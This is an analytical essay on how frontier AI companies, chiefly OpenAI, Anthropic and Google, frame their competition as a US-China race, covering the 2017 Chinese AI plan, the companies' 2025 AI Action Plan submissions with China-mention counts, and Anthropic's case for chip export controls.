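# How AI companies describe their competition as a race between the United States and China

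## Two competitions, and how to tell which one a text describes

People use "the AI race" for two competitions. In one, a handful of companies, most of them American, try to build the most capable AI systems and compete for the customers, staff, chips and capital they need to do it. In the other, the United States and China compete for economic weight, military advantage and influence over whose technology the rest of the world adopts. The two overlap because the American side of the second consists largely of the companies in the first. But they call for different remedies, since a rule that slows Chinese developers does nothing to stop two firms in San Francisco from pressuring each other to rush.

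The leaders of these companies write about both competitions. In essays, testimony and submissions to government, they often present the contest with China as the one that matters, and critics suspect that this serves their interests. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) distinguished the two competitions in its headline and called the story of an escalating US–China race "powerful, yet misleading". The commercial contest is also public. In February 2026, Fortune ran headlines about a clash over Super Bowl advertising between OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the rival Claude, and about Google's Gemini taking market share from ChatGPT.

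### The vocabulary

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Inter-company rivalry is the competition among these developers. China-race framing means describing AI competition mainly as a contest between China and either the United States or democracies in general. Using the term doesn't imply that this contest does or doesn't exist. China may be a serious competitor and still be a small part of why a particular company is in a hurry.

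In the more dramatic versions of the race, the prize is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". How much a race to AGI matters depends on what one expects AGI to lead to. If the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage over all the others, a lead of a few months could be decisive. If AI is more like electricity, the race has no finishing line, and what matters is how widely a country's factories and hospitals use AI.

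Race dynamics are the pressure that a competitor's progress puts on a developer to move faster or take less care. Even careful developers can feel it, because each may prefer a slower pace but fear being the only one to slow down. Some researchers hoped to make advanced AI safe by building it purely as a tool, with no goals of its own. Everitt and colleagues warn that even if this were possible, people might not resist building AI that pursues goals, especially when several organisations are competing for the benefits. Two governments can put the same pressure on each other, which is one reason the two competitions are so easy to confuse.

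Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run their models. Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter it. Governments can try to restrict chips, which are physical goods, but it is much harder for them to recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

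### Five questions to put to a text

Asking five questions about a text is a better way to tell which competition it describes than searching for the words "competition" and "leadership", since most of the texts mention both.

1. Whom does the author name as the rival? The answer may be the Chinese state, Chinese companies, authoritarian governments in general, another American developer, or nobody at all.
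2. What does the author blame for the pressure to hurry? This can differ from the answer to the question before it. An executive might name China as the adversary and still admit that the company rushes because of a competitor down the road.
3. What does the author ask for? Money, chips for domestic use, fewer rules, tighter controls and a general slowdown are very different requests, and authors have attached the word "China" to all of them.
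4. Whom would the request bind or cost? The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, points out that limits on chip exports close off a huge market for hardware sellers, and have left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". A developer that buys chips, and has none to sell to China, gives up much less.
5. What does the author say of commercial rivals? Silence, praise, complaint and an offer to cooperate each suggest a different picture of the competition.

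The fourth question is probably the most useful. An author can talk about rivals without committing to anything, but a request has consequences that an outsider can trace. A request that benefits its author can still be right, but the benefit makes the author's sincerity weak evidence for it, so the case has to rest on the facts about China.

### From China's 2017 plan to "Situational Awareness"

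In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The English text, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), describes AI as "a new focus of international competition". The rivals are "the world's major developed countries", which the State Council said were drawing up their own AI strategies to strengthen their competitiveness and security. The plan's goals were for China to be in step with advanced levels by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. AGI is not among those goals. The State Council also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

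Triolo and Goodrich (2018) observed in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set targets.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to China from this plan. Its author co-wrote a paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others criticizing the race narrative, so her chronology needs checking against the documents where they exist.

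Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, summarises a New Yorker account in which OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. When the officials asked for evidence, he reportedly answered, "I've heard things." They looked into it and found no sign of such a project, and one of them later called the claim a sales pitch. Kanchwala names none of the officials and gives no reply from Altman or OpenAI, so this remains an allegation. If the account is accurate, Altman was already using a race with China to argue for funding OpenAI before the company had published its charter.

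That charter, which dates from 2018, describes a different race, in which the rivals are other AGI projects. It names no country. OpenAI expressed concern about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

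The promise would bind OpenAI itself and require it to give something up, which is rare among these texts. But it applies only near the end of the race, it leaves OpenAI to judge whether the other project is safety-conscious enough, and the same charter commits the company to staying "on the cutting edge" until then. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but by then Altman (2026) had set out a newer list of commitments, *Our principles*, with no such pledge. He did not mention China in it, but he wrote that OpenAI expected periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts", and he warned of a future in which "a small handful of companies" hold power through superintelligence.

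OpenAI put the charter before Congress almost at once, attaching the full text to a statement for a House subcommittee on 18 April 2018 (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). Clark, then the company's strategy and communications director, wanted the United States to lead. He proposed shared ethical norms, more funded doctoral places (including for students from abroad), retraining for workers, and better government measurement of AI progress. He never named China. He also doubted that export-style restrictions could work, because AI capabilities were software that spread easily and ran on standard hardware, so "traditional control regimes" did not seem to apply. The US government introduced controls on the hardware four and a half years later.

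Eight days before Clark's statement, Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. In CNN's transcript, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which laws would help and which would not. Zuckerberg supported simpler privacy disclosures, user control over data, and special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition. But he added that American companies still had to be able to innovate in those areas, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". *5 Questions to Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, from Senator Sullivan's office, reproduces a separate exchange in which he called Chinese internet companies "a real strategic and competitive threat".

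His prepared notes, which press photographers captured on camera, went further. Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* quotes a line saying that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". The rivals here are Chinese firms rather than the Chinese state, AGI is not part of the argument, and the requests are for light rules and no break-up. Transformer treats the testimony as an early use of the race story to head off regulation. That reading fits the notes but is slightly unfair to the answer to Hatch, in which Zuckerberg accepted some rules. The AI Now Institute finds the same argument in later fights, including those over a federal data protection law and a 2022 package of antitrust reforms.

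From 2021, advocates of the race framing used it to ask for more from government. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its report that year. According to Transformer, the commissioners warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer argues that the policy came partly from a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. The AI Now Institute calls the wider shift "AI arms race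 2.0", in which advocates who had for years used the rivalry to argue against regulation also began using it to argue for public investment, subsidies and export controls.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the argument furthest in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", as Transformer quotes him, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy to beat China. He then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. A person who believes a forecast may reasonably bet on it, so the fund doesn't refute his argument, but it is relevant to who gains from it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits the essay with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence from Silicon Valley conversation into the mainstream. The US-China Economic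 and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, later formally recommended such a project for AGI. Seven years earlier, Altman had reportedly warned officials of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

By the end of 2024 the framing was common among the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an argument for keeping chips from China. Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China*, reported Altman's support for the incoming president in the AI race.

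Both descriptions seem to have been in use from early on, for different audiences, so the worry about China in 2024 did not simply replace the 2018 worry about a race among developers. If the New Yorker's account is right, Altman was describing a race with China to intelligence officials before his company published its fears of a race among developers. Kanchwala adds that Altman adjusted the story to the listener, stressing national competition to government officials and careful international coordination to people worried about safety.

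### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of the China-race framing tend to conflate three claims. The first, omission, is that an author leaves the rivalry between companies out of a particular text. The second, displacement, is that a company's writing as a whole describes the contest with China instead of that rivalry. The third, policy effect, is that the framing changes what governments do. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. None depends on whether China is in fact racing, since an accurate account of that race can replace an account of company rivalry just as well as an inaccurate one can.

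Omission is the easiest to establish, because it takes only a careful reading of one text, but it also proves the least. Clark left China out of his 2018 testimony, and nobody infers that OpenAI was hiding China. A company answering a government question about chip exports has no particular reason to discuss its competition for subscribers. Omission is better evidence when the subject calls for the missing part, as when an executive explains why the industry cannot slow down but doesn't mention the other companies in it.

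To identify displacement, a reader needs one company's essays, filings, testimony and interviews from several years, sorted by audience. The reader then checks whether the company ever attributes its own haste to its competitors, and how prominently. One clear statement of that kind to policymakers counts heavily against the charge. OpenAI did rather well on this test in 2018, when it gave Congress a charter about competition between AGI projects. Sorting by audience matters because a company could tell researchers about rival labs but tell officials only about China, and a reader who looked at all its writing together could miss the omission.

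A policy effect is the hardest of the three to show, because it is a claim about causes. Showing that the policy came after the argument is not enough. One would want officials' documents or recollections showing that the argument influenced them, and some reason to think they would have acted differently without it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", and called this an open secret in Washington. That is informed testimony about how policy is made there, but it cannot show which decisions would have been different without the argument.

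Even where the framing clearly mattered, it may not have come from the companies. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the 2022 chip controls to a few people with ties to a Washington research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and to the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the National Security Commission on AI. This suggests that the controls owed at least as much to a policy network with its own convictions as to lobbying by frontier developers. An assessment of the framing's influence should also include attempts that failed. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, a developer's co-founder took the China story directly to intelligence officials, who checked it and did not believe him.

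## What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told the US government in 2025

Three days after his inauguration in January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to write a national plan for AI. On 6 February the White House science office and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, asked the public what the plan should contain. They took comments until 15 March and received more than 10,000, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). Anthropic responded on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google responded on 13 March. Competitors rarely answer the same question for the same readers within a week, so the differences between these three responses are informative.

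The new administration framed its request for comments around American dominance, so companies that wanted something from it could see what language to use. Trump's order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global dominance in AI. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that Lynne Parker, a senior official in the science office, called the request the "first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance".

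### OpenAI's five proposals

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, wrote in the letter opening the company's submission that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was "determined to overtake us by 2030". His main example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a free reasoning model called R1 in January. He conceded that R1 was at best on par with several American models, but he took it as a sign that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He also called DeepSeek "state-controlled" without citing evidence.

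The letter lists four strategic advantages for China. The first two are that China, as an authoritarian state, can gather resources quickly, and that it can use its overseas infrastructure programme to push countries towards Chinese AI. The other two are laws in America and allied countries that OpenAI wanted changed, namely state rules on AI and copyright rules that do not clearly protect AI training.

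OpenAI proposed that developers who voluntarily share information about their models with one federal office should get liability protections, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane cited a count of 781 AI bills in the states that year and gave California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of powerful models, as an example of what he wanted overridden. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could do this. OpenAI connected the proposal to China by arguing that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is true, at least for a model that people can download from abroad, but federal rules have the same weakness, so it doesn't explain why the federal government should regulate AI instead of the states. The argument for federal regulation is the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules,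 which would be just as high if China had no AI industry. In the detailed proposal, Lehane mentions China only once, as an example of a country that spies on companies.

Export policy, by contrast, directly concerns China. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 had sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one and abolish the caps on how much compute those countries could buy. China and a few aligned countries would stay in the bottom tier. Lehane suggested extending the controls on these countries to chips for large-scale inference (running a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). He also wanted the US to coordinate global bans on CCP-aligned infrastructure, including chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

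Still, most of the section is about customers elsewhere, and in it Lehane largely equated beating China with selling American AI to everyone else. Borrowing two terms from business plans, he defined the "Total Addressable Market" as the whole world except China and its few allies, and the "Serviceable Addressable Market" as the countries that would prefer to build AI on "democratic rails".

OpenAI relied most heavily on competition with China in its copyright section, where it asked the government to protect AI training under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of a copyrighted work without its owner's consent. If Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American ones lose fair use, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". That claim needs much more support than he gave it. Without fair use, American developers would have to license copyrighted works,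 or do without those whose owners refused. That could be slow and expensive, and it might reduce the US lead, but Lehane didn't estimate by how much. He also asked the government to monitor ongoing litigation and weigh in where "pro-innovation principles" were at stake. OpenAI was then a defendant in copyright suits brought by The New York Times and by authors.

The infrastructure section contains the longest list of requests:

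- public investment vehicles such as a sovereign wealth fund, along with tax credits and loans
- government guarantees and advance commitments to buy compute
- a National Transmission Highway Act to speed up power lines, fibre connections and gas pipelines
- special economic zones where data centres and power plants could get permits faster, possibly with a national security waiver from environmental review
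- use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put certain orders first, for turbines and transformers.

In his covering letter, Lehane presented new infrastructure as a way to compete with China. He warned that if the US didn't move fast, hundreds of billions of dollars in global funds would flow to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP". But part of the purpose of his request for public finance was to help newer companies compete with hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He wrote that data centres are expensive, "particularly for newcomers seeking to compete against established hyperscalers with vast resources".

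In the letter, Lehane also justified government adoption of AI by China's "ambitious targets" for using it in its administration and military, but the detailed section on adoption doesn't mention China. There he complained about procurement, saying that security approval for a cloud product takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. He proposed a faster route for vendors that met criteria such as being incorporated in the US and having a "first-party" model (one the vendor built itself) that ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test. He also wanted agencies to be able to buy from frontier developers and "not just their legacy IT providers".

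### Counting the mentions

Transformer reported that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. A recount of OpenAI's submission supports the figure of more than 30. The table counts every use of "PRC" (People's Republic of China), "CCP", "China" and "Chinese" in each submission, including compounds such as "CCP-led" but excluding web addresses. A company counted as mentioning American competitors if it named another American AI developer or one of that developer's models.

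| | Lehane, for OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| "PRC" | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| "CCP" | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| "China" | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| "Chinese" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All four terms | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| "DeepSeek" | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| American AI competitors named | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's total of 36 mentions falls to 33, still more than 30, if phrases like "CCP-led China" count once instead of twice. Nineteen of the 36 are in the covering letter, the part a busy official is most likely to read. Ten are in the section on exports, four in copyright, two in infrastructure, one in state laws and none in government adoption. So Transformer's second claim is true only if the letter's summaries count as part of the proposals.

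Keyword counts are a crude measure. Anthropic (2025) used "adversary" or "adversarial" eight times, usually with China as the obvious candidate, but a search for "China" finds only one of these passages. The counts therefore don't show that Anthropic cared a sixth as much about China as OpenAI did. They are better evidence of where in a document a company thought the word was useful.

### Anthropic and Google answer the same question

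Anthropic mentioned China mostly in connection with chips. It recommended controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia made for sale to China, which the existing rules didn't cover. It wanted countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign agreements with the US before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It also wanted to lower the limit on orders exempt from review, which was then 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $40 million. Alongside these controls, the submission recommended funding for the agency that enforces them. Amodei makes the full case for the controls in his essays.

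Some of Anthropic's other proposals depended little on competition with China. It projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and asked for 50 more gigawatts for the AI industry by that year. It warned in that section that authoritarian governments might lure American developers abroad with cheap energy, but the sources in its footnote are about the Middle East. Anthropic also proposed that the government identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and supply AI systems to help with it. This would be an enormous potential market, and Anthropic did not support the proposal by claiming that China would otherwise do the same thing first.

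OpenAI's Lehane used DeepSeek's R1 model to show how close China had come to the United States in AI, while Anthropic used it to argue for safety testing. Anthropic reported that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was clearly malicious, and concluded that the government should be able to test any powerful model, "foreign or domestic". It also said that its own latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of bioweapons development. It added that developers like itself should be required to test for such dangers if evidence showed that AI posed critical national security risks.

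Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions China in only one paragraph, which is about patents. Google said that China's US patent grants had grown by over 30% in the last year, and warned that foreign holders of wrongly granted patents could use them to block American AI. It wanted easier access to the procedure for challenging such patents. Elsewhere, Google referred to "a global AI competition" without naming a rival. Its complaints about foreign governments were about regulations that burdened American companies, and it singled out the EU for its disclosure rules. Google's public summary of the submission did not name a rival country either.

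On the same day, Google and OpenAI both asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, protect AI training under copyright law, speed up permits for energy projects and make government procurement easier. Google argued that copyright exceptions let AI learn from existing knowledge and spare developers long, unpredictable negotiations with rights holders. These are ordinary commercial and scientific reasons, which readers can weigh against the interests of writers and publishers. OpenAI made some of the same points, but it also told the government that refusing would mean losing to China. Google made nearly all of these requests without the China argument, which shows that they don't depend on it, though not that OpenAI was insincere in using it.

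### The five questions

| | Lehane, for OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named rival | The CCP, with DeepSeek and Huawei | China and unnamed "adversaries" | No country |
| Reason to hurry | China's 2030 target and a narrowing lead | Powerful AI expected as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Rising demand for compute and power, and a lead that is "not assured" |
| Main requests | Relief from state laws, fair use, public finance, wider markets | Tighter chip controls, federal testing, security at AI companies, power | Relief from state laws, fair use, export rules that burden cloud providers less |
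| Who would bear the cost | State legislatures, copyright holders, taxpayers, Chinese suppliers | Chip sellers and some of their foreign customers, and developers if testing becomes compulsory | State legislatures, copyright and patent holders, competing software vendors |
| Commercial rivals | Unnamed "hyperscalers" and "legacy IT providers" | Unnamed, apart from a claim that Claude leads on many benchmarks | Unnamed "legacy vendors" |

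None of the three companies said it was hurrying because of other American developers, but the government had asked about national policy, so the omission reveals little. The submissions still reflected rivalry between companies, though indirectly. Google suggested that officials might "combat anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices" among sellers of government software. It didn't name Microsoft, but it had filed a complaint about Microsoft's cloud licensing with the European Commission six months earlier.

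OpenAI's infrastructure and procurement proposals come closest to displacement. The passages on hyperscalers and legacy providers show that the company had domestic competitors in mind, yet its covering letter presented both proposals as ways to compete with China. Both reasons could be sincere, but an official who read only the letter would not have learned that domestic competitors also stood to lose.

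The companies disagreed most sharply about chips. Anthropic wanted to tighten the diffusion rule for countries in the middle tier, OpenAI's Lehane wanted to leave far fewer countries in that tier, and Google objected that the rule imposed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. Each position suits the company's business. Anthropic doesn't sell chips. OpenAI sells its models around the world and wants more countries to be able to run them. Google rents out computing power from data centres in many countries, so limits on where the chips can go also restrict its cloud business.

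Anyone predicting Anthropic's submission from its commercial interests alone would have got two of the biggest items wrong, which is a good reason not to dismiss the companies' arguments. Anthropic was also facing copyright suits in March 2025, from authors and music publishers, and protection for AI training would have suited it as much as OpenAI or Google. Yet it asked for nothing on copyright and no relief from state laws. Perhaps it preferred to use its ten pages for other things, or perhaps it expected OpenAI and Google to do the lobbying.

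### The same language in Congress

The companies' vocabulary predates the Action Plan. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages by theme. Three beliefs recurred among industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism".

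AI nationalism is the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. It is broader than the idea of a race with China. In one of Leach's examples, Altman asked senators not to stop innovation by smaller companies and open-source researchers, a request that doesn't involve a foreign rival. In another, Rijul Gupta, head of the deepfake detection company DeepMedia, warned against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation, which a person could oppose without believing in a race. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, came closer to describing a race when he said that concerns about security and abuse had to be balanced against "preserving the U.S. lead".

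Leach argues that industry witnesses linked unfettered AI development to American values, and that senators then took up the idea. The quotations don't really establish that order. Chris Coons, the senator quoted on China, worried at the first hearing that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, while Dally testified at the third hearing and Gupta at the fifth. The witnesses quoted from the first hearing talked about innovation, not China. Leach also gives representative examples without saying how common each theme was, so we can't tell from the study whether AI nationalism dominated the hearings or merely came up in them. The study does show that both cautious and enthusiastic senators were comfortable with the language almost two years before the companies wrote to the White House.

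In July 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman argued in a Washington Post article, "Who will control the future of AI?", that the choice was between a future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, with no third option. He asked for better security at AI companies, large investments in infrastructure, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international arrangements for setting norms, possibly modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI's submission eight months later repeats the first three requests. Its closest counterpart to the fourth is a compact among allies, meant to compete with China's alliances.

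In May 2025, two months after the submission, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave. He said that the American lead over China was not large, and that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous". In 2023, at the first of the hearings Leach studied, Altman had proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. He could have made the China argument then too, so it can't by itself explain why he changed his mind about licensing.

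### What the Action Plan took up

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, the officials who signed its introduction, wrote that "The AI race is America's to win" and called the plan a "roadmap to victory". In a statement at the front of the plan, Trump said that "global competitors" are racing to exploit AI and that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He didn't name China there, but Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described the policy as seeking American supremacy "in the race with China".

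Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

If anything, the officials favored the word "race" more than the companies had. Lehane used it once, in the passage on copyright. Google used it once in its main text, and Anthropic didn't use it. All four texts use "dominance", a word that appeared in Trump's order in January, so the administration was repeating its own language when it used the word again in July. Lehane put the order's sentence containing the word at the top of OpenAI's submission, Google quoted a version of that sentence in its summary, and Anthropic opened by supporting "America's dominance and leadership".

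Some of the policies overlap too:

- Anthropic had asked for intelligence on adversaries' AI development to become a top priority. The White House told the intelligence agencies and several departments to prioritise, collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects.
- OpenAI had wanted federal testers to check foreign models for back doors and malign influence. The plan has the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's talking points.
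- OpenAI and Google had asked for federal override of state laws. They got less than that: agencies should limit AI funding to states with burdensome rules, but should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws".
- OpenAI had complained about the advantages of hyperscalers. The White House observed that start-ups and academics often had to sign long contracts with hyperscalers to get compute, and proposed a financial market in which they could buy it more flexibly.

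The companies pointed out the plan's resemblance to their proposals. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations "reflect" its submission, which could mean that officials adopted its ideas or only that they agreed with them. The company still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards as next steps. In an October letter to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the plan's recognition of the importance of "chips, data, talent and energy". *AI in America*, the policy blueprint on which OpenAI based most of its proposals, had called the same four things the keys to winning.

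None of this proves that the companies influenced the plan. With more than 10,000 comments, officials could have found support for almost any policy they already favoured. Several of the overlapping ideas are also fairly obvious. A government worried about foreign AI would probably think of spying on it without Anthropic's suggestion. The companies also had reason to write what the administration wanted to hear, so the administration probably had some influence on their submissions. Transformer suggests that influence may also have come through ties between Trump's AI appointees and Silicon Valley investors. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, and the science adviser Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. People with those backgrounds might have written the same plan without reading any of the submissions.

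Better evidence that the companies persuaded the administration would be a distinctive proposal that officials could only have got from one company, such as OpenAI's top-20 test for vendors or Anthropic's threshold for smuggling agreements. The companies and the administration would share an enthusiasm for American dominance whether the companies had persuaded the administration, flattered it, or simply agreed with it.

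## Anthropic's argument for keeping advanced chips from China

Anthropic's March 2025 submission listed the chip controls it wanted but spent little space on why. The reasons are in a series of texts from October 2024 to June 2026, most of them essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The argument has four steps:

1. How capable an AI model is depends mostly on how much compute its developer has.
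2. China has the talent, energy and data to build frontier models, but it can't get enough advanced chips.
3. AI may soon decide which countries are militarily strong, and it could make dictatorships almost impossible to overthrow.
4. Chip controls therefore decide who leads, so democracies should keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from China.

There is a good deal of evidence on the first two steps, while the third is mostly a forecast. The fourth also depends on the leading side doing something useful with its lead, which the list leaves out.

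### From an "entente" to a flat refusal

The earliest version of the argument appears in a few paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei's mostly hopeful essay about medicine and economic growth. He wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. His "current guess" at a remedy was an "entente strategy", a term from a then-forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its advantage in AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

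Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety campaigner, called this plan "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. He added in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that other people privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". A coalition that hopes to admit everyone and a campaign to hold one country down would both start by cutting off the chips, so an outsider could hardly tell them apart for the first few years.

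Over the next fifteen months Anthropic put more emphasis on withholding chips and hedged less. In December 2025 its head of national security, Chhabra (2025), presented the argument to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He asked senators to remember above all that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) close the gap. A month later Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the United States should "absolutely not" sell China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He compared such sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

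Amodei returned to the inclusive half of the plan in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described a coalition whose members would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries, and admit any country that met their standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. He called two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step towards tighter controls.

### Why cheap Chinese models made Amodei want tighter controls

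Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made the controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier. Many people had instead concluded that chips mattered less than they had thought, and that the controls might have failed.

His reasoning starts from scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better as developers put more compute into training them. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less. If one of these doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million.

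Amodei argues that companies don't keep the $5 million they save, because a smarter model is worth so much more than a cheaper one. They still spend the $10 million, or more, and train a better model. Greater efficiency therefore makes every chip more valuable. If China could buy millions of chips, it would get more out of them with DeepSeek's methods than without, so the US would have more reason to withhold them.

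Amodei also thought people had misread DeepSeek's costs. The widely quoted figure of about $6 million covered one training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and left out the rest of the company's research. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a better model in his view, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train 9 to 12 months earlier. He guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Allowing for that, and for V3 being somewhat worse than the best American models, he would have expected its training to cost about an eighth as much as theirs, so V3 was roughly on trend. He cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, but warned that nobody could be certain of this. If the reports were right, the number of chips DeepSeek had was within a factor of two or three of what the big American developers had, and its success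 was weak evidence of what a lab could do without chips.

This is a good answer to people who thought efficiency had made chips unimportant. But efficiency also makes any given level of capability cheaper to reach. At Amodei's rate, a model that costs $64 million to train this year would cost $16 million next year and $4 million the year after. Controls can keep China behind the United States, but they can only delay when China gets a model good enough for a particular purpose.

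Chip controls do more to address the first of Amodei's two fears about China than the second. The first is that China will use better AI to dominate other countries, which depends on who is ahead. The second is that its government will use AI to watch and repress its own citizens, which may require only a model that is good enough. Amodei conceded a year later that AI-enabled repression might be the default outcome within China.

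In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei said he would not focus on whether the company threatened American developers like Anthropic, although he thought many claims about the threat to US leadership were greatly overstated. He described DeepSeek's staff as smart, curious researchers and said his concern was the government they answered to. He could reasonably leave the business question aside, since the export controls could be right or wrong regardless of what happened to Anthropic's sales. Still, he was asking the government to restrict supplies to a firm that gave away a product much like Anthropic's. He also wrote that there was "just no comparison" between Claude and DeepSeek on coding or on having a well-designed style of interacting with people.

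### What eleven times the compute would buy

Chhabra told senators that, among the main resources for frontier AI, China lagged meaningfully only in compute. It had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. It produced far more science and engineering graduates, and its manufacturing and defence industries were more than twice the size of America's. But the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and their makers probably produced about a hundred times as many.

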